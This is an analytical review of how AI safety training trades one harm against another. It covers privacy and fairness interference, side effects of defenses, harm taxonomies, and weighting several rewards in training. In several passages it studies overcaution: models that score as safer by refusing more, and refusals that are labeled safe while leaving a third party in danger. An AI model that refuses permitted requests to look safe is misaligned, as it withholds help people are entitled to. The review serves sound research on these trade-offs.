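Qian and colleagues scored each weight's importance by approximating how much the error would change if that weight were set to zero. They ranked the weights once on the privacy examples and once on the fairness examples, and selected those near the top of both lists. From these, they excluded weights that also mattered for general tasks and set the rest to zero. In Mistral-7B, this removed about 30 of the 59 million weights in each module they edited.

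This edit raised both scores in all four model families without fine-tuning. Removing weights at random did not have this effect. So the original models could have gained privacy without losing fairness.

Interference between privacy and fairness doesn't explain all of these results. Fairness awareness fell even when half of the training examples were about fairness, and Llama2-7B got worse at both privacy and fairness. Fine-tuning on only 100 examples also lowered both scores. This looks more like general damage, since the models had already been through safety training and the new examples may have overwritten some of it. The data may also have been flawed, because the answers in BeaverTails may have been worse than the ones the models were already giving.

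The edit may also have succeeded because it made the model refuse more often. The edited version of Qwen2-7B wrote "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" more often, and every test question invited a bad answer, so a model could raise both scores just by refusing more. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed, but those benchmarks don't measure whether a model refuses harmless questions about, say, religion or personal data.

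Comparisons between models give little sign that reducing one harm inherently makes another worse. *aiXamine* (2026) ran 46 tests on more than 120 models and found privacy nearly independent of the other qualities it measured. If protecting privacy usually weakened other kinds of safety, the models with the best privacy scores would tend to do worse on those other kinds. The result also suggests that ordinary safety training does little for privacy, so a model with a good overall safety record may still leak personal data.

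### Side effects across many defenses

The experiments on privacy and fairness covered one pair of harms and a few models. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models, each defended against one kind of risk, to see how the other risks changed. The researchers built 18 of the models from three base models and six defenses, and other researchers had published the remaining 14. The defenses included preference training, deleting dangerous knowledge, editing the parts of a model that produce stereotypes, and differential privacy. The researchers used nine measures, which covered safety, fairness and privacy.

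Of 166 possible side effects, 128 (77.1%) were statistically significant, compared with about eight expected by chance at a 5% threshold. Most of the significant effects made the other risk worse, some by more than 100%. Others reduced it, as one would expect if a model represents several harms in similar ways. Defenses against unfairness mostly increased privacy risks, while privacy defenses had mixed effects on fairness.

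Simple tests would miss some of the damage. A defended model could look safe when asked directly for private information but be more vulnerable to a data-extraction attack, which uses specially designed prompts to recover text that the model has memorized.

Meng and colleagues also tested whether general damage from further training was the cause. For four cases in which a defense had increased another risk, they gave the base models a matching amount of ordinary training with no defensive purpose. The other risk did not increase, so general damage can't fully explain these four cases. It could still explain some of the privacy and fairness results from Qian and colleagues, who used different models and data.

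They then looked for neurons, small units inside the model, whose activity moved the two risks in opposite directions. In five cases, they repeated the defensive training but froze the weights belonging to those neurons. This offset between 35% and 196% of the increase in the other risk, and the defense still met its original target. (A figure above 100% means that the other risk ended up lower than before the defense.)

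This is probably the best evidence for interference, because only the set of adjustable weights changed, while the training data and the training goal stayed the same. But Meng and colleagues picked the five cases because they showed a conflict, and the smallest reduction still left almost two thirds of the increase. One of the nine measures was over-refusal, so some of the 128 effects may reflect the familiar trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness.

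### The Value Alignment Tax

*Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) proposes a single measure of how much changing one value disturbs the others. It studies ten broad values from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including security, power, tradition and benevolence, rather than categories of harm. Each of the 29,568 items in the dataset describes an everyday scene and an action that supports or violates a value. A model rates the actions from 1 to 5. Chen and Shen then steer the model toward or away from a target value, using examples in the prompt or training, and ask it to rate the actions again.

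They convert the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1, where a higher score means more support for the value. The average change in the target value is the gain. Next, they take each pair of values and calculate the correlation, R, between their changes across the dataset. A correlation near 1 means that the two values rise and fall together, and one near −1 means that one rises as the other falls. The overall tax combines these correlations:

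tax = √(sum of all R² / number of values)

In one of their examples, set at a crowded health fair, a model first wrote that it would guide families to the services they needed and watch their children. After prompts that discouraged power, it wrote that it would avoid directing anyone and wait quietly while the families managed alone. The model became less controlling, as intended, but also less helpful.

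Chen and Shen tested DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and Qwen3-4B. When they steered with prompts, gains ranged from −0.18 to 0.83, where a negative gain means the target value moved the wrong way. The tax stayed between 0.09 and 0.15. They also trained Qwen3-4B toward or away from four values, by imitation and by direct preference optimization. Training toward security lowered the model's security score by an average of 0.12 with imitation and 0.15 with preference optimization. The largest average gain was 0.25, from imitation training against stimulation, the desire for novelty and excitement. Most of the other average gains were below 0.1.

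They conclude that similar gains can come with different taxes, so developers who look only at the target value will miss side effects. The advice is sensible, but these figures support it only weakly. Gemini had a gain of 0.83 and a tax of 0.13, while GPT-4o-mini had a gain of 0.02 and a tax of 0.14. If changing the target value caused the tax, a much larger change should usually produce a larger tax. The estimates also had standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.02, so many of the differences between taxes could be noise.

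The tax is also low. If every pair of values had the same correlation, the formula would give a tax of three times that correlation. (This leaves out each value's correlation with itself, which would push the tax to at least 1.) A tax of 0.12 therefore corresponds to a typical correlation of only 0.04. Some of the tax may be ordinary variation in the answers. Measuring the tax for a model that rated the same items twice, with no steering in between, would show how much, but Chen and Shen don't report this.

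Even a high tax wouldn't necessarily indicate a tension between values. The measure counts joint changes in either direction, so the tax rises whether steering a model away from power makes it more benevolent or less. Chen and Shen chose this deliberately because they regard any unintended change as a loss of control. But some values are related in meaning, so one would expect them to change together. Conformity, tradition and security often had the highest individual taxes, and people who care about one of these tend to care about the others.

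Side effects were much more visible in an earlier study that counted any change in a value, however small. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, used questionnaires to score two small models on 17 values. Asking the models to play a role, defined by details such as a job and a personality type, changed an average of 14.6 values in Gemma-2B and 7.7 in Llama3-8B. Strengthening a single feature of the models' internal activity changed only 4.3 and 4.2, respectively. A role naturally affects many values, but the difference still suggests that how many values change depends heavily on the method and is not fixed by the values themselves.

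The small gains limit what the Value Alignment Tax can show about training. When training toward security lowers a model's emphasis on security, the other changes can't be attributed to improved security. A convincing test would need training that clearly raises the target value, a comparison with an unsteered model, and a measure that separates harmful changes from welcome ones.

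## Do detailed harm taxonomies bring the tensions back?

Developers can see a tension between harms only if their data show which harms each reply causes. A harm taxonomy should provide this information, because it lists categories of harm for labeling data, testing models or filtering replies. Some taxonomies now have dozens or even thousands of categories, and the largest preference datasets record the kind of harm. But developers usually reduce these labels to "safe" or "unsafe" before training, and almost no taxonomy includes the harm that a refusal can cause.

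### Fourteen categories, one label

For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected provocative questions, many from Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, and had Alpaca-7B, a small model with little safety training, write several replies to each. More than 70 crowdworkers then checked the replies against 14 categories of harm: hate speech, discrimination, violence, financial crime, privacy violation, drugs and weapons, non-violent unethical behavior, sexual content, controversial topics, misinformation, terrorism, self-harm, animal abuse and child abuse. Workers could give a reply several labels, and they judged it together with the question, so a reply that defused a dangerous question counted as safe. About 55% of the verdicts in the full dataset were "unsafe".

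Some categories often applied to the same reply. The correlation between discrimination and hate speech was 0.41. If each label applied to 10% of replies, that correlation would mean that about 47% of the replies with one label also had the other. Violence also overlapped with "non-violent unethical behavior". Ji, Liu and colleagues explain that their violence category includes help with crimes that require no physical force.

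Up to this point the data preserve the kind of harm. But a reply counts as safe only if it is flagged in none of the 14 categories, so a leaked address and a recipe for methamphetamine both get the same label, "unsafe". Workers then ranked the replies to each question by harmlessness, with every safe reply above every unsafe one. When two unsafe replies did different kinds of harm, the worker had to weigh one harm against the other and record only the resulting order. Workers agreed on whether a reply was safe 82% of the time, but on harmlessness comparisons only 61% of the time. Differences in how they weighed the harms may explain part of this gap, though close calls between similar replies would also lower agreement.

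Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) turned this kind of data into a training method in *Safe RLHF*. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a separate cost model on the harmlessness data. The cost model gives each reply a harmfulness score, C. It learns from the rankings through the Bradley-Terry formula, and it also learns to put harmful replies above zero and harmless ones below. The error for this second task is

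error = ln(1 + exp(−s × C))

where s is 1 for a harmful reply and −1 for a harmless one. A harmful reply that scores 0.2 has an error of 0.60, and a harmless reply with the same score has an error of 0.80. The value of s is the same for a privacy violation, a threat and a slur.

The language model then learns to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit. Training subtracts λ × C from the helpfulness reward, and λ rises while the average cost is above the limit. Because the limit applies to the average, a low cost on one kind of harm can offset a high cost on another. Suppose the limit is zero, and half of the prompts concern privacy and half concern insults. If the privacy replies average 0.6 and the insult replies average −1.0, the overall average is −0.2. The model meets the limit even though its privacy replies are, on average, on the harmful side of zero.

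Dai and colleagues started from a mathematical framework that allows any number of costs, each with its own limit, but they used only one. They wanted to separate harmlessness from helpfulness, and one cost model is enough for that.

### Nineteen categories and three levels of severity

The same group later published *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a more detailed dataset with 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, 19 harm categories and three levels of severity. The new categories include mental manipulation, psychological harm, cybercrime, environmental damage and copyright violations. Language models wrote 78% of the questions, one category at a time, and people and AI labeled the answers jointly.

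Some categories on the longer list overlapped. Economic crime and white-collar crime had a correlation of 0.55, which is unsurprising because embezzlement fits both definitions. Privacy violations overlapped with cybercrime, and insults with discrimination. Ji, Hong and colleagues describe a trade-off in which finer categories overlap more. They don't test this by labeling the same answers with a shorter list, and most pairs of categories had low or negative correlations. Still, the explanation is plausible, since splitting a category tends to produce categories with similar meanings.

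These correlations are between labels on the same reply, so they provide little evidence about tension. The strong negative correlation between mental manipulation and cybercrime means only that a text about one is rarely about the other, not that training a model to manipulate people less would make it help hackers more. Finding a tension would require comparing two replies to the same question to see, for example, whether the one that protects privacy better also puts someone in more danger.

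The severity levels depend mostly on how many people a harm affects and who has to respond to it. The table gives shortened examples for three of the categories.

| Category | Minor | Moderate | Severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy violation | Accidentally revealing a friend's contact details | Disclosing health or financial records | Leaking millions of sensitive records |
| Physical harm | Scrapes and other small injuries | Serious injury or death | Injuries or deaths on a large scale |
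| Psychological harm | Everyday anxiety | Long-term depression that may lead to suicide | Widespread trauma after a terrorist attack |

The severe level is for harms to groups, so one person's death is moderate, the same level as disclosing someone's health records. A developer who used these levels to decide which of the two harms to avoid would get a tie. The scale works better when the choice is between disclosing a friend's address, which would be minor, and a suicide, which would be moderate.

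Ji, Hong and colleagues used the labels to train a filter. It identified the severity level correctly for 85% of pairs and the exact set of categories for 71%, although it caught fewer than half of the minor harms. Software can therefore often identify the kind of harm, but the cost model that guides training uses only the harmlessness ranking and the safe-or-unsafe label, as in Safe RLHF. Its scores tracked the safety grades people gave to replies, so the single number probably carries some information about how bad a reply is. But a developer can't tell from it whether the problem is privacy or violence.

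### What filters and benchmarks do with their categories

Other developers use harm taxonomies mainly to block messages or to grade models. *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Llama Guard 4 as Meta's latest safeguard model, which reads a prompt, or a prompt and a reply, and outputs "safe" or "unsafe". It also lists every category an unsafe message violates. The 14 default categories include violent crimes, privacy, hate, self-harm, defamation, elections and specialized advice, and developers can rewrite the definitions for their product. NVIDIA's page *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* traces the categories to a taxonomy by MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks.

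The AILuminate benchmark from MLCommons uses 12 categories, covering physical, non-physical and contextual hazards. According to *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, it is meant to give chat systems safety grades that can guide developers, buyers and policymakers. It tests single replies to single prompts, and the first version excluded hazards that appear only over a longer context, such as bias. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's AI institute, says that several leading models earned a "Good" or "Very Good" rating under normal use. It also warns that training for safety, fairness or privacy has tended to degrade the other two. A benchmark that leaves out bias can't show whether a model earned its safety grade by becoming less fair.

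IBM's Granite Guardian has a general category called "harm" and narrower ones within it. Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) trained the first version to detect social bias, profanity, sexual content, unethical behavior, violence and jailbreaks, and developers can add their own risks. The first version has no privacy category, so a leaked address would have to be classed as unethical behavior or general harm.

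Annotators for Granite Guardian could also mark a reply as an "AI refusal", but the finished model does not detect refusal as a risk. The closest risk it detects is "answer relevance", which covers replies that don't address the question. Padhi and colleagues treat this as a fault in systems that answer from retrieved documents, and they list it separately from the harms.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a filter from the company Astroware AI, has by far the longest list, with 46 policies and 2,940 subcategories. Its developers use them to generate training examples and to check for gaps in coverage. For every harmful subcategory, they also generate harmless prompts with similar vocabulary, such as a journalist's or a doctor's question on the same topic. This teaches the filter to respond to intent rather than keywords and should reduce over-refusal. But HaloGuard reads only the user's prompt, before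 any reply exists, so even with this many subcategories it can't compare the harms of two replies.

A graded scale doesn't solve the problem either. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) labels 1.5 million images, requests and replies using 15 categories and 55 subcategories, but gives each item at most one category. Requests and replies also get one of five safety levels based on the votes of three automatic judges, ranging from agreement that the item is safe, through degrees of dispute, to agreement that it is unsafe. The filter converts these levels into one continuous risk score. Suppose one judge objected to a reply because it revealed an address, and another approved it because it might save a life. The reply would probably score in the middle of the scale, among replies that are merely ambiguous.

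### The friend's address on a content checklist

Most of these taxonomies consist of content categories, which define a harm by what a text says or asks for. In practice, this includes some categories named after effects. PKU-SafeRLHF defines "physical harm" as causing injury, but its annotators see only a question and an answer, so they judge the text.

In the case of the user whose friend has sent a goodbye message, reply A helps find the friend's home address, and reply B declines and gives the number of a crisis line. Under Meta's default definitions for Llama Guard 4, reply A is unsafe because it violates the privacy category, which covers "sensitive, personal information about private individuals". Reply B is safe because it violates no category. Giving the number of a crisis line doesn't enable, encourage or excuse self-harm, as the self-harm category requires, and it isn't specialized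 medical advice.

In the earlier example, replies A and B scored (4, 1) and (0, 5) for privacy harm and physical danger. The checklist reduces these scores to (1, 0) and (0, 0), which removes the tension before anyone combines the harms. Reply B now looks better on privacy and no worse on danger, so no choice of weights could favor reply A.

More categories of the same kind wouldn't bring the tension back. The danger in reply B comes from what it leaves out, so it has no offending sentence to label. A content checklist can even penalize a safer reply. Reply D, which urges the user to call the emergency services, would pass. But if it also explained how to recognize an overdose, a filter might reasonably flag it as medical advice.

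Developers already partly account for the downside of refusing by counting it as lost helpfulness. In Safe RLHF, reply D would probably earn a higher helpfulness reward than reply B. But helpfulness in BeaverTails means how well a reply answers the prompt, and the person in danger here is the friend, whom value sensitive design would call an indirect stakeholder, rather than the user. A threat to the friend's life would appear in the data as a less complete answer, and a developer would see a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness when the real one is between physical safety and privacy.

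### Categories based on consequences

A consequence category defines a harm by what happens to someone, such as injury or loss of privacy. In principle, it can apply to a refusal as easily as to a dangerous answer.

*AgentDoG2* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, has 11 such categories for AI agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools. Annotators read the full record of an agent's work and look for evidence of real-world harm. Each category has a threshold. Psychological harm, for example, requires documented distress, fear or damage to well-being in an identifiable person, so offensive text alone is not enough.

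One of the 11, "functional and opportunity harm", covers material losses to legitimate tasks and "concrete user opportunities". Its definition excludes a "reasonable clarification or safe refusal", so it doesn't record what users lose from those responses. The exclusion is understandable, because an agent would otherwise be marked down for stopping when it should. But the definition doesn't help with the friend's address, where the difficult question is whether refusing is reasonable.

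The labeling rules have a similar effect. Annotators first decide whether the agent behaved safely, and they label a harm only if it didn't. Suppose an agent declined to look up the address and the friend died. The death would fit the definition of physical harm, but annotators would probably judge the refusal safe and label no harm. If the agent sent the address instead, they could label a privacy harm. Annotators also give each unsafe record only one main harm, so if a record involved both a leak and an injury, the label would leave one out.

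Choosing that one harm is difficult for AI systems. In *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) used a related scheme with ten harm categories and asked models to name the main harm in unsafe records. The best model matched the annotators 40.6% of the time, and GPT-5.4 matched them 30.2%. Newer models may do better, but some of the errors probably come from the task itself, because annotators often had to choose among several harms that fit.

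Consequences are also harder to observe in a chat than in an agent's work. An agent's record may show that it deleted a file or sent a message to the wrong person. A chat ends with a reply, and labelers can't tell whether the user was a friend or whether help arrived in time. AgentDoG2's annotators note whether a harm occurred or was only possible. With chat replies, nearly every harm would be only possible, and labelers would have to estimate how likely it was.

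Khan and Prithula (2026) go further, though only in theory. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* lists 66 harms, from injury and job loss to the loss of "individual control, agency, and choice". Their definition includes damage from an event or condition as well as from an action, so it could cover what happens after a refusal. It also allows for several harms at once. In one example, automated decisions reduce students' control over their education, which is a loss of agency and may also involve manipulation and discrimination. The paper separately lists who can suffer harm, including individuals, marginalized groups and ecosystems, which would make the friend harder to overlook.

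Khan and Prithula also say that a harm is more serious if it is irreversible, because nobody can repair the damage, or if it lasts a long time, because its effects accumulate. If the friend's address were disclosed, the friend could move or seek protection, with considerable hardship, but could not recover from death. A developer could use this as a reason to give danger more weight than privacy.

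But the attributes are too coarse to settle many cases. Khan and Prithula rank whole categories by how irreversible they are. Physical harm comes third of 11, and reputational or identity harm, which includes several losses of privacy, comes fifth, so a bruise would count as harder to reverse than a ruined reputation. They discuss both attributes as steps toward a numerical score but give no formula for combining them.

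They also point out that reversibility matters a great deal in utilitarianism but little in rights-based ethics, where a violation is wrong even if someone later repairs the damage. The weight of an irreversible harm would therefore still depend on a moral judgment that the taxonomy leaves open.

### Values with no category

As another check on these lists, the table compares the 13 values of value sensitive design with the content categories of PKU-SafeRLHF and the consequence categories of AgentDoG2. The matches are approximate.

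| Value | PKU-SafeRLHF | AgentDoG2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human welfare | Physical harm, psychological harm, violence, public health | Physical, psychological and financial harm |
| Ownership and property | Copyright, economic crime | Financial harm |
| Privacy | Privacy violation | Privacy and confidentiality harm |
| Freedom from bias | Discriminatory behavior | Fairness harm |
| Universal usability | None | Public service harm, in part |
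| Trust | None | Reputational and interpersonal harm |
| Autonomy | Mental manipulation, in part | None |
| Informed consent | None | None |
| Accountability | None | Compliance and auditability harm |
| Courtesy | Insulting behavior | None |
| Identity | None | None |
| Calmness | Psychological harm, in part | Psychological harm, in part |
| Environmental sustainability | Environmental damage | Physical harm, in part |

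Neither list has a category for informed consent or identity. Consent appears inside other definitions, such as unauthorized access to private information, but neither list treats its absence as a harm in itself. Khan and Prithula's longer list adds breaches of trust and loss of agency but has no entry for informed consent either.

The category of mental manipulation only partly covers autonomy. Ji, Hong and colleagues define it as covertly influencing someone for the manipulator's benefit. That definition wouldn't apply to a model that refuses to tell an experienced climber about a dangerous route, so a taxonomy with no other category for autonomy would make excessive caution look harmless.

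Researchers have found that detoxified models became worse at predicting African-American English, so they may serve its speakers less well. A taxonomy without a category for universal usability can miss this tension, because an annotator who looked at one clumsy reply would have no reason to label it discriminatory.

### Five requirements for showing a tension

For a taxonomy to reveal a tension between harms and keep it visible during training, five conditions would have to hold:

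- Annotators can give a reply several labels, since a single main category hides the other harms.
- They label both replies to the same prompt, because the tension lies in the difference between them.
- A refusal can count as harmful, including to people other than the user.
- The separate labels reach the training objective, so that the language model doesn't learn only from a safe-or-unsafe verdict.
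- Developers state how they weigh one harm against another.

The table applies these conditions to each taxonomy. "Possible" means that the categories would allow it if someone used them that way.

| Taxonomy | Several labels | Both replies labeled | Refusing can be a harm | Separate labels reach training | Stated weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BeaverTails, with Safe RLHF | Yes | Yes | No | No, only a verdict and a ranking | Only that safe ranks above unsafe |
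| PKU-SafeRLHF | Yes | Yes | No | No, only a verdict and a ranking | Severity levels, used in the filter |
| Llama Guard 4 | Yes | Possible | No | No | No |
| AILuminate | Grades whole systems | No | No | No | An overall rating |
| Granite Guardian | Yes | Possible | No | No | No |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | One per prompt | No | No, but wrongly blocked prompts count as errors | No | No |
| SafeAtlas-VL | No | Yes | No | No | No |
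| AgentDoG2 | No | Possible | Not if the refusal is safe | No | No |
| Khan and Prithula | Yes | Possible | Possible | No | Reversibility and duration, without a formula |

When developers use a filter's output as a training reward, the filter's categories may have no effect. ThinkSafe's safety reward, for instance, doesn't include a list of violated categories.

BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF come closest to meeting the conditions. Researchers could already search them for some tensions by taking two replies to the same question and subtracting one reply's harm labels from the other's. If one reply violates privacy without insulting anyone, and the other insults someone without violating privacy, the differences for privacy and insults have opposite signs. About three quarters of the questions in the smaller version of BeaverTails have three different replies, so there are many pairs to compare.

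A simple count would overstate the problem, because another reply might avoid both harms. Researchers would have to count only the questions where every available reply does one harm or the other. That count would still miss the case of the friend's address, because annotators had no category for the danger in reply B.

Such a category would be harder to annotate. Annotators would have to think about people who never appear in the conversation and events that may not happen, and they would probably disagree more than they do about slurs. Almost any refusal could lead to some harm, so the category would need a threshold, such as a specific person at risk of serious injury. That threshold would include Reply B but exclude a refusal to write a rude poem.

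With that label, the record for the friend's address would show a privacy harm for reply A and a risk of death for reply B. Someone would still have to write a rule for choosing between them, perhaps that a risk to life outweighs disclosing an address to a person who appears to be a friend. The rule might be wrong, since stalkers can pose as friends, but people could read it and object.

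## Can training keep the harms separate?

Since at least 2022, developers have had ways to start training from a separate score for each kind of harm. They eventually have to combine the scores, because each training step changes the model in only one direction. Two of the clearest examples, from DeepMind and OpenAI, combine them early, as an average or a weighted sum. Recent research on training with several objectives often treats harmlessness as one objective beside helpfulness, without separating the harms.

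### Sparrow's 23 rules

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues trained Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, to follow 23 rules. One was "Do not make statements which are threatening", and others banned stereotypes, financial advice and claims to have feelings. The team drew on published lists of harms and consulted a legal expert about the rules on professional advice.

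Paid raters saw one rule at a time, tried to make the chatbot break it, and recorded whether it had. The researchers used these records to train a rule model, which reads a conversation and a rule and estimates the probability that the chatbot broke that rule. A second reward model learned from comparisons in which raters picked the best of several possible replies.

Asking about specific rules gave better data than asking about harm in general. Raters agreed more when they judged specific rules (0.53) than when they judged general harmfulness (0.37), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The rule model was also better at detecting whether a conversation broke any rule. It scored 0.85, against 0.77 for a general safety classifier trained on the same conversations, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With half of the data, it still scored 0.81. Asking about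 general harm was still useful, because raters who probed for any kind of harm found at least 19 conversations with harms that no rule covered. These were all misinformation or information hazards, the category that includes leaks of private facts.

So Sparrow's training data did keep the harms apart. The reward did not. During reinforcement learning, Glaese and colleagues averaged the scores for all the rules and added the result to the preference score. Suppose a reply almost certainly threatens the user, so that its probability of following that rule is 0.01, and it certainly follows the other 22. Its average is

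(22 + 0.01) / 23 = 0.957

A reply that broke only the rule against stereotypes would get the same average. Training rescaled the averages by their usual spread, so the drop from 1 had a larger effect than its size here suggests, but the effect was still the same for both rules. When Sparrow chose among several finished replies, it used the geometric mean instead, which multiplies the 23 probabilities and takes the 23rd root of the product. The threatening reply then scores 0.82. The geometric mean penalizes a single clear breach more heavily, but it also treats every rule alike.

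Raters tested 18 of Sparrow's rules by trying to make it break one in each conversation, and they succeeded 8% of the time. Sparrow improved on most rules, but not on those against stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. The researchers had collected less data for these five, partly to protect raters from distressing material. They also suspect that web searches gave Sparrow convincing support for bad answers, and that raters who compared replies for general quality sometimes picked ones that broke rules the raters hadn't been shown.

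Bias got worse after reinforcement learning. The researchers scored it from −1 to 1, where a positive number means that the model leans toward stereotypes. On questions about people where the context didn't settle the answer, the score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, with increases in 10 of 11 categories. Much of this increase seems to have come from the trained model answering when it should have said that it didn't know. On a test of gender and pronouns, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.10.

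A rule about stereotypes cannot prevent all unfairness, because raters apply it to one conversation at a time. A chatbot can follow the rule in every reply and still rarely mention women when people ask about notable scientists. Fairness therefore needs both its own rule and a measurement across many replies.

### Many statements, one sum

OpenAI's later method also breaks safety into small judgments, but an AI grader makes them. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wrote yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as that it contains a short apology, refuses, criticizes the user, or answers at least part of the request. The grader estimates the probability that each statement is true. Training then multiplies each probability, φ, by a weight, w, and adds the results to an ordinary helpfulness reward:

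total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The weights are fitted to ranked examples. For a request that the model should refuse, a polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, which ranks above an answer. The fitting procedure searches for weights that score the better reply at least 1 point higher. Suppose the helpfulness reward gives a polite refusal 1 point and a full answer 3. With weights of 0.5 for an apology, 2 for refusing and −3 for answering, the refusal totals 3.5 and the answer 0, which is more than the required 1-point gap. Each type of response has only about 20 weights, so a laptop can fit them in minutes.

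Mu and colleagues compared this method with training on helpfulness alone and with training that also used safety labels from people. Researchers judged the replies without knowing which model had written them. The table gives percentages, and the combined score is the harmonic mean of the other two.

| Training | Free of unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
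| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

The method greatly reduced over-refusal but produced a slightly less safe model than human labels did. It needed only 518 hand-labeled replies, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions. When people turn detailed instructions into preference pairs, the data can contain too few examples of a bad refusal, a problem this method avoids. For this reason, the first model trained on the human labels refused every safe request in the test.

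These good results concern when and how to refuse. The policy in the experiment covered four kinds of content: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The category of a request determines whether the model should refuse it, refuse with extra care or comply, and the statements then check whether it did. Apart from a few about tone, the published examples don't address how a reply would affect anyone. If the policy told the model to refuse requests for a private address, reply B in the earlier example, which declines to help find the suicidal friend, would get the higher sum. As with the content checklists, the sum would not reflect the danger to the friend unless someone wrote a statement about it.

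### Several rewards and the Pareto front

In multi-objective training, a developer gives each goal its own reward and tries to raise all the rewards. Usually the developer chooses a weight for each reward and trains on the weighted sum, which is called scalarization. Different weights lead to different models. The models worth considering form the Pareto front, the set in which no reward can be raised without lowering another.

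Suppose a developer can train any of four models and gives each one two scores from 0 to 10, one for protecting privacy and one for protecting people from physical danger.

| Model | Privacy | Physical safety | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Models 1, 2 and 3 are on the Pareto front. Model 4 is not, because model 2 is better at both privacy and safety. But model 2 never has the highest weighted sum. If privacy has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, model 1 scores 2 + 7w, model 3 scores 9 − 7w, and model 2 always scores 5. For any w, model 1 or model 3 scores at least 5.5. A developer who tried every weight would see only these two extreme models and might conclude that no balanced one existed. If model 2 scored 6 on both values, it would have the highest sum when w was between about 0.43 and 0.57.

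Other rules can find it as it is. Picking the model whose lowest score is highest, for example, selects model 2.

A developer could still get the same balance by using model 1 for half of all conversations and model 3 for the rest, which averages 5.5 on both scores. A single model that varied its behavior could do this too. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) mentions a mathematical analysis of when weighted sums can reach the whole front, but notes that the analysis's guarantees depend on strong assumptions about randomness and numerical stability. The mixture is also a strange balance, because half of the conversations would get a privacy score of 2 and the other half a safety score of 2.

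### Steps that miss a joint improvement

A weighted sum can also go wrong within a single training step. Suppose a model has only two adjustable numbers, x and y. Raising x by 1 raises the privacy reward by 4 and lowers the safety reward by 1. Raising y by 1 raises both rewards by 1. With equal weights, the average effect of x is 1.5 and that of y is 1, so training raises x by 1.5 and y by 1 (times a small step size). The privacy reward rises by 7 and the safety reward falls by 0.5, even though raising y alone would improve both.

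Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, adapt a method that starts with the weighted step and adds a correction, limited in length, that most helps whichever objective is doing worst. If the correction can be up to 0.4 times as long as the weighted step, a setting they used for some models, the new step in this example raises x by about 1.0 and y by about 1.5, so privacy gains 5.5 and safety gains 0.5. They also cap each objective's weight in the correction at the weight the developer chose for it, because the original method tended to overcorrect toward objectives with small weights.

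The paper uses direct preference optimization, with a separate set of preference pairs for each objective. In one experiment the objectives were the quality and brevity of summaries, and they conflicted in 60% of the 92,858 pairs, where the better summary was the longer one. A similar count for privacy and physical danger would show fairly directly how often those two objectives conflict. But the safety experiment, which used pairs from BeaverTails, treated harmlessness as a single objective alongside helpfulness.

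Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with about 4 billion parameters at five weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness. Their method usually produced a better combination of the two than a plain weighted sum or a rival method did, but the advantage varied. When GPT-5.1 judged the replies with instructions to put harmlessness first, it chose theirs 79% of the time in one comparison and 43% in another. When harmlessness had a high weight in training, their models were slightly less harmless than the rivals and much more helpful.

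### Interference between objectives

Even with sensible weights, some objectives may improve while others get worse. Lu and Jiang call this cross-objective interference and tested for it with nine existing ways of weighting rewards and one of their own. In the main experiment, small models solved math problems and earned separate rewards for a correct answer, a clear layout and a short reply. Lu and Jiang counted interference when one objective fell well below its peak while another kept improving.

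Interference appeared in 19 of 30 training runs, and accuracy was the objective that got worse every time. Qwen2.5-1.5B finished with 53.5% of its answers correct when trained for accuracy alone, but only 35.9% when trained with all three rewards weighted equally. Since only the set of rewards differed, most of the drop must come from training on them together. But 18 of the 19 cases were on two versions of this model. On the newer Qwen3-1.7B, the same procedure improved all three objectives under most weightings. So interference depends on the model as well as the objectives, and a developer can't assume that two goals conflict because they did in an earlier model.

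Lu and Jiang proved a rule for predicting the effect of a small step:

change in a reward ≈ step size × covariance of that reward with the combined score

The covariance is positive if, among the replies the model currently writes, those with a higher combined score also tend to have a higher score on that reward. To apply this to harms, suppose half of a model's replies score 1 for privacy, 0.2 for avoiding offense and 0.3 for physical safety, for a total of 1.5. The other half score 0, 0.9 and 0.9, for a total of 1.8. The covariance of privacy with the total is

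0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0) × (1.5 − 1.8) = −0.075

Training will favor the second kind of reply, and privacy will get worse even though it has the same weight as the other two. A developer could predict this before the step from the separate scores, but not from the totals alone.

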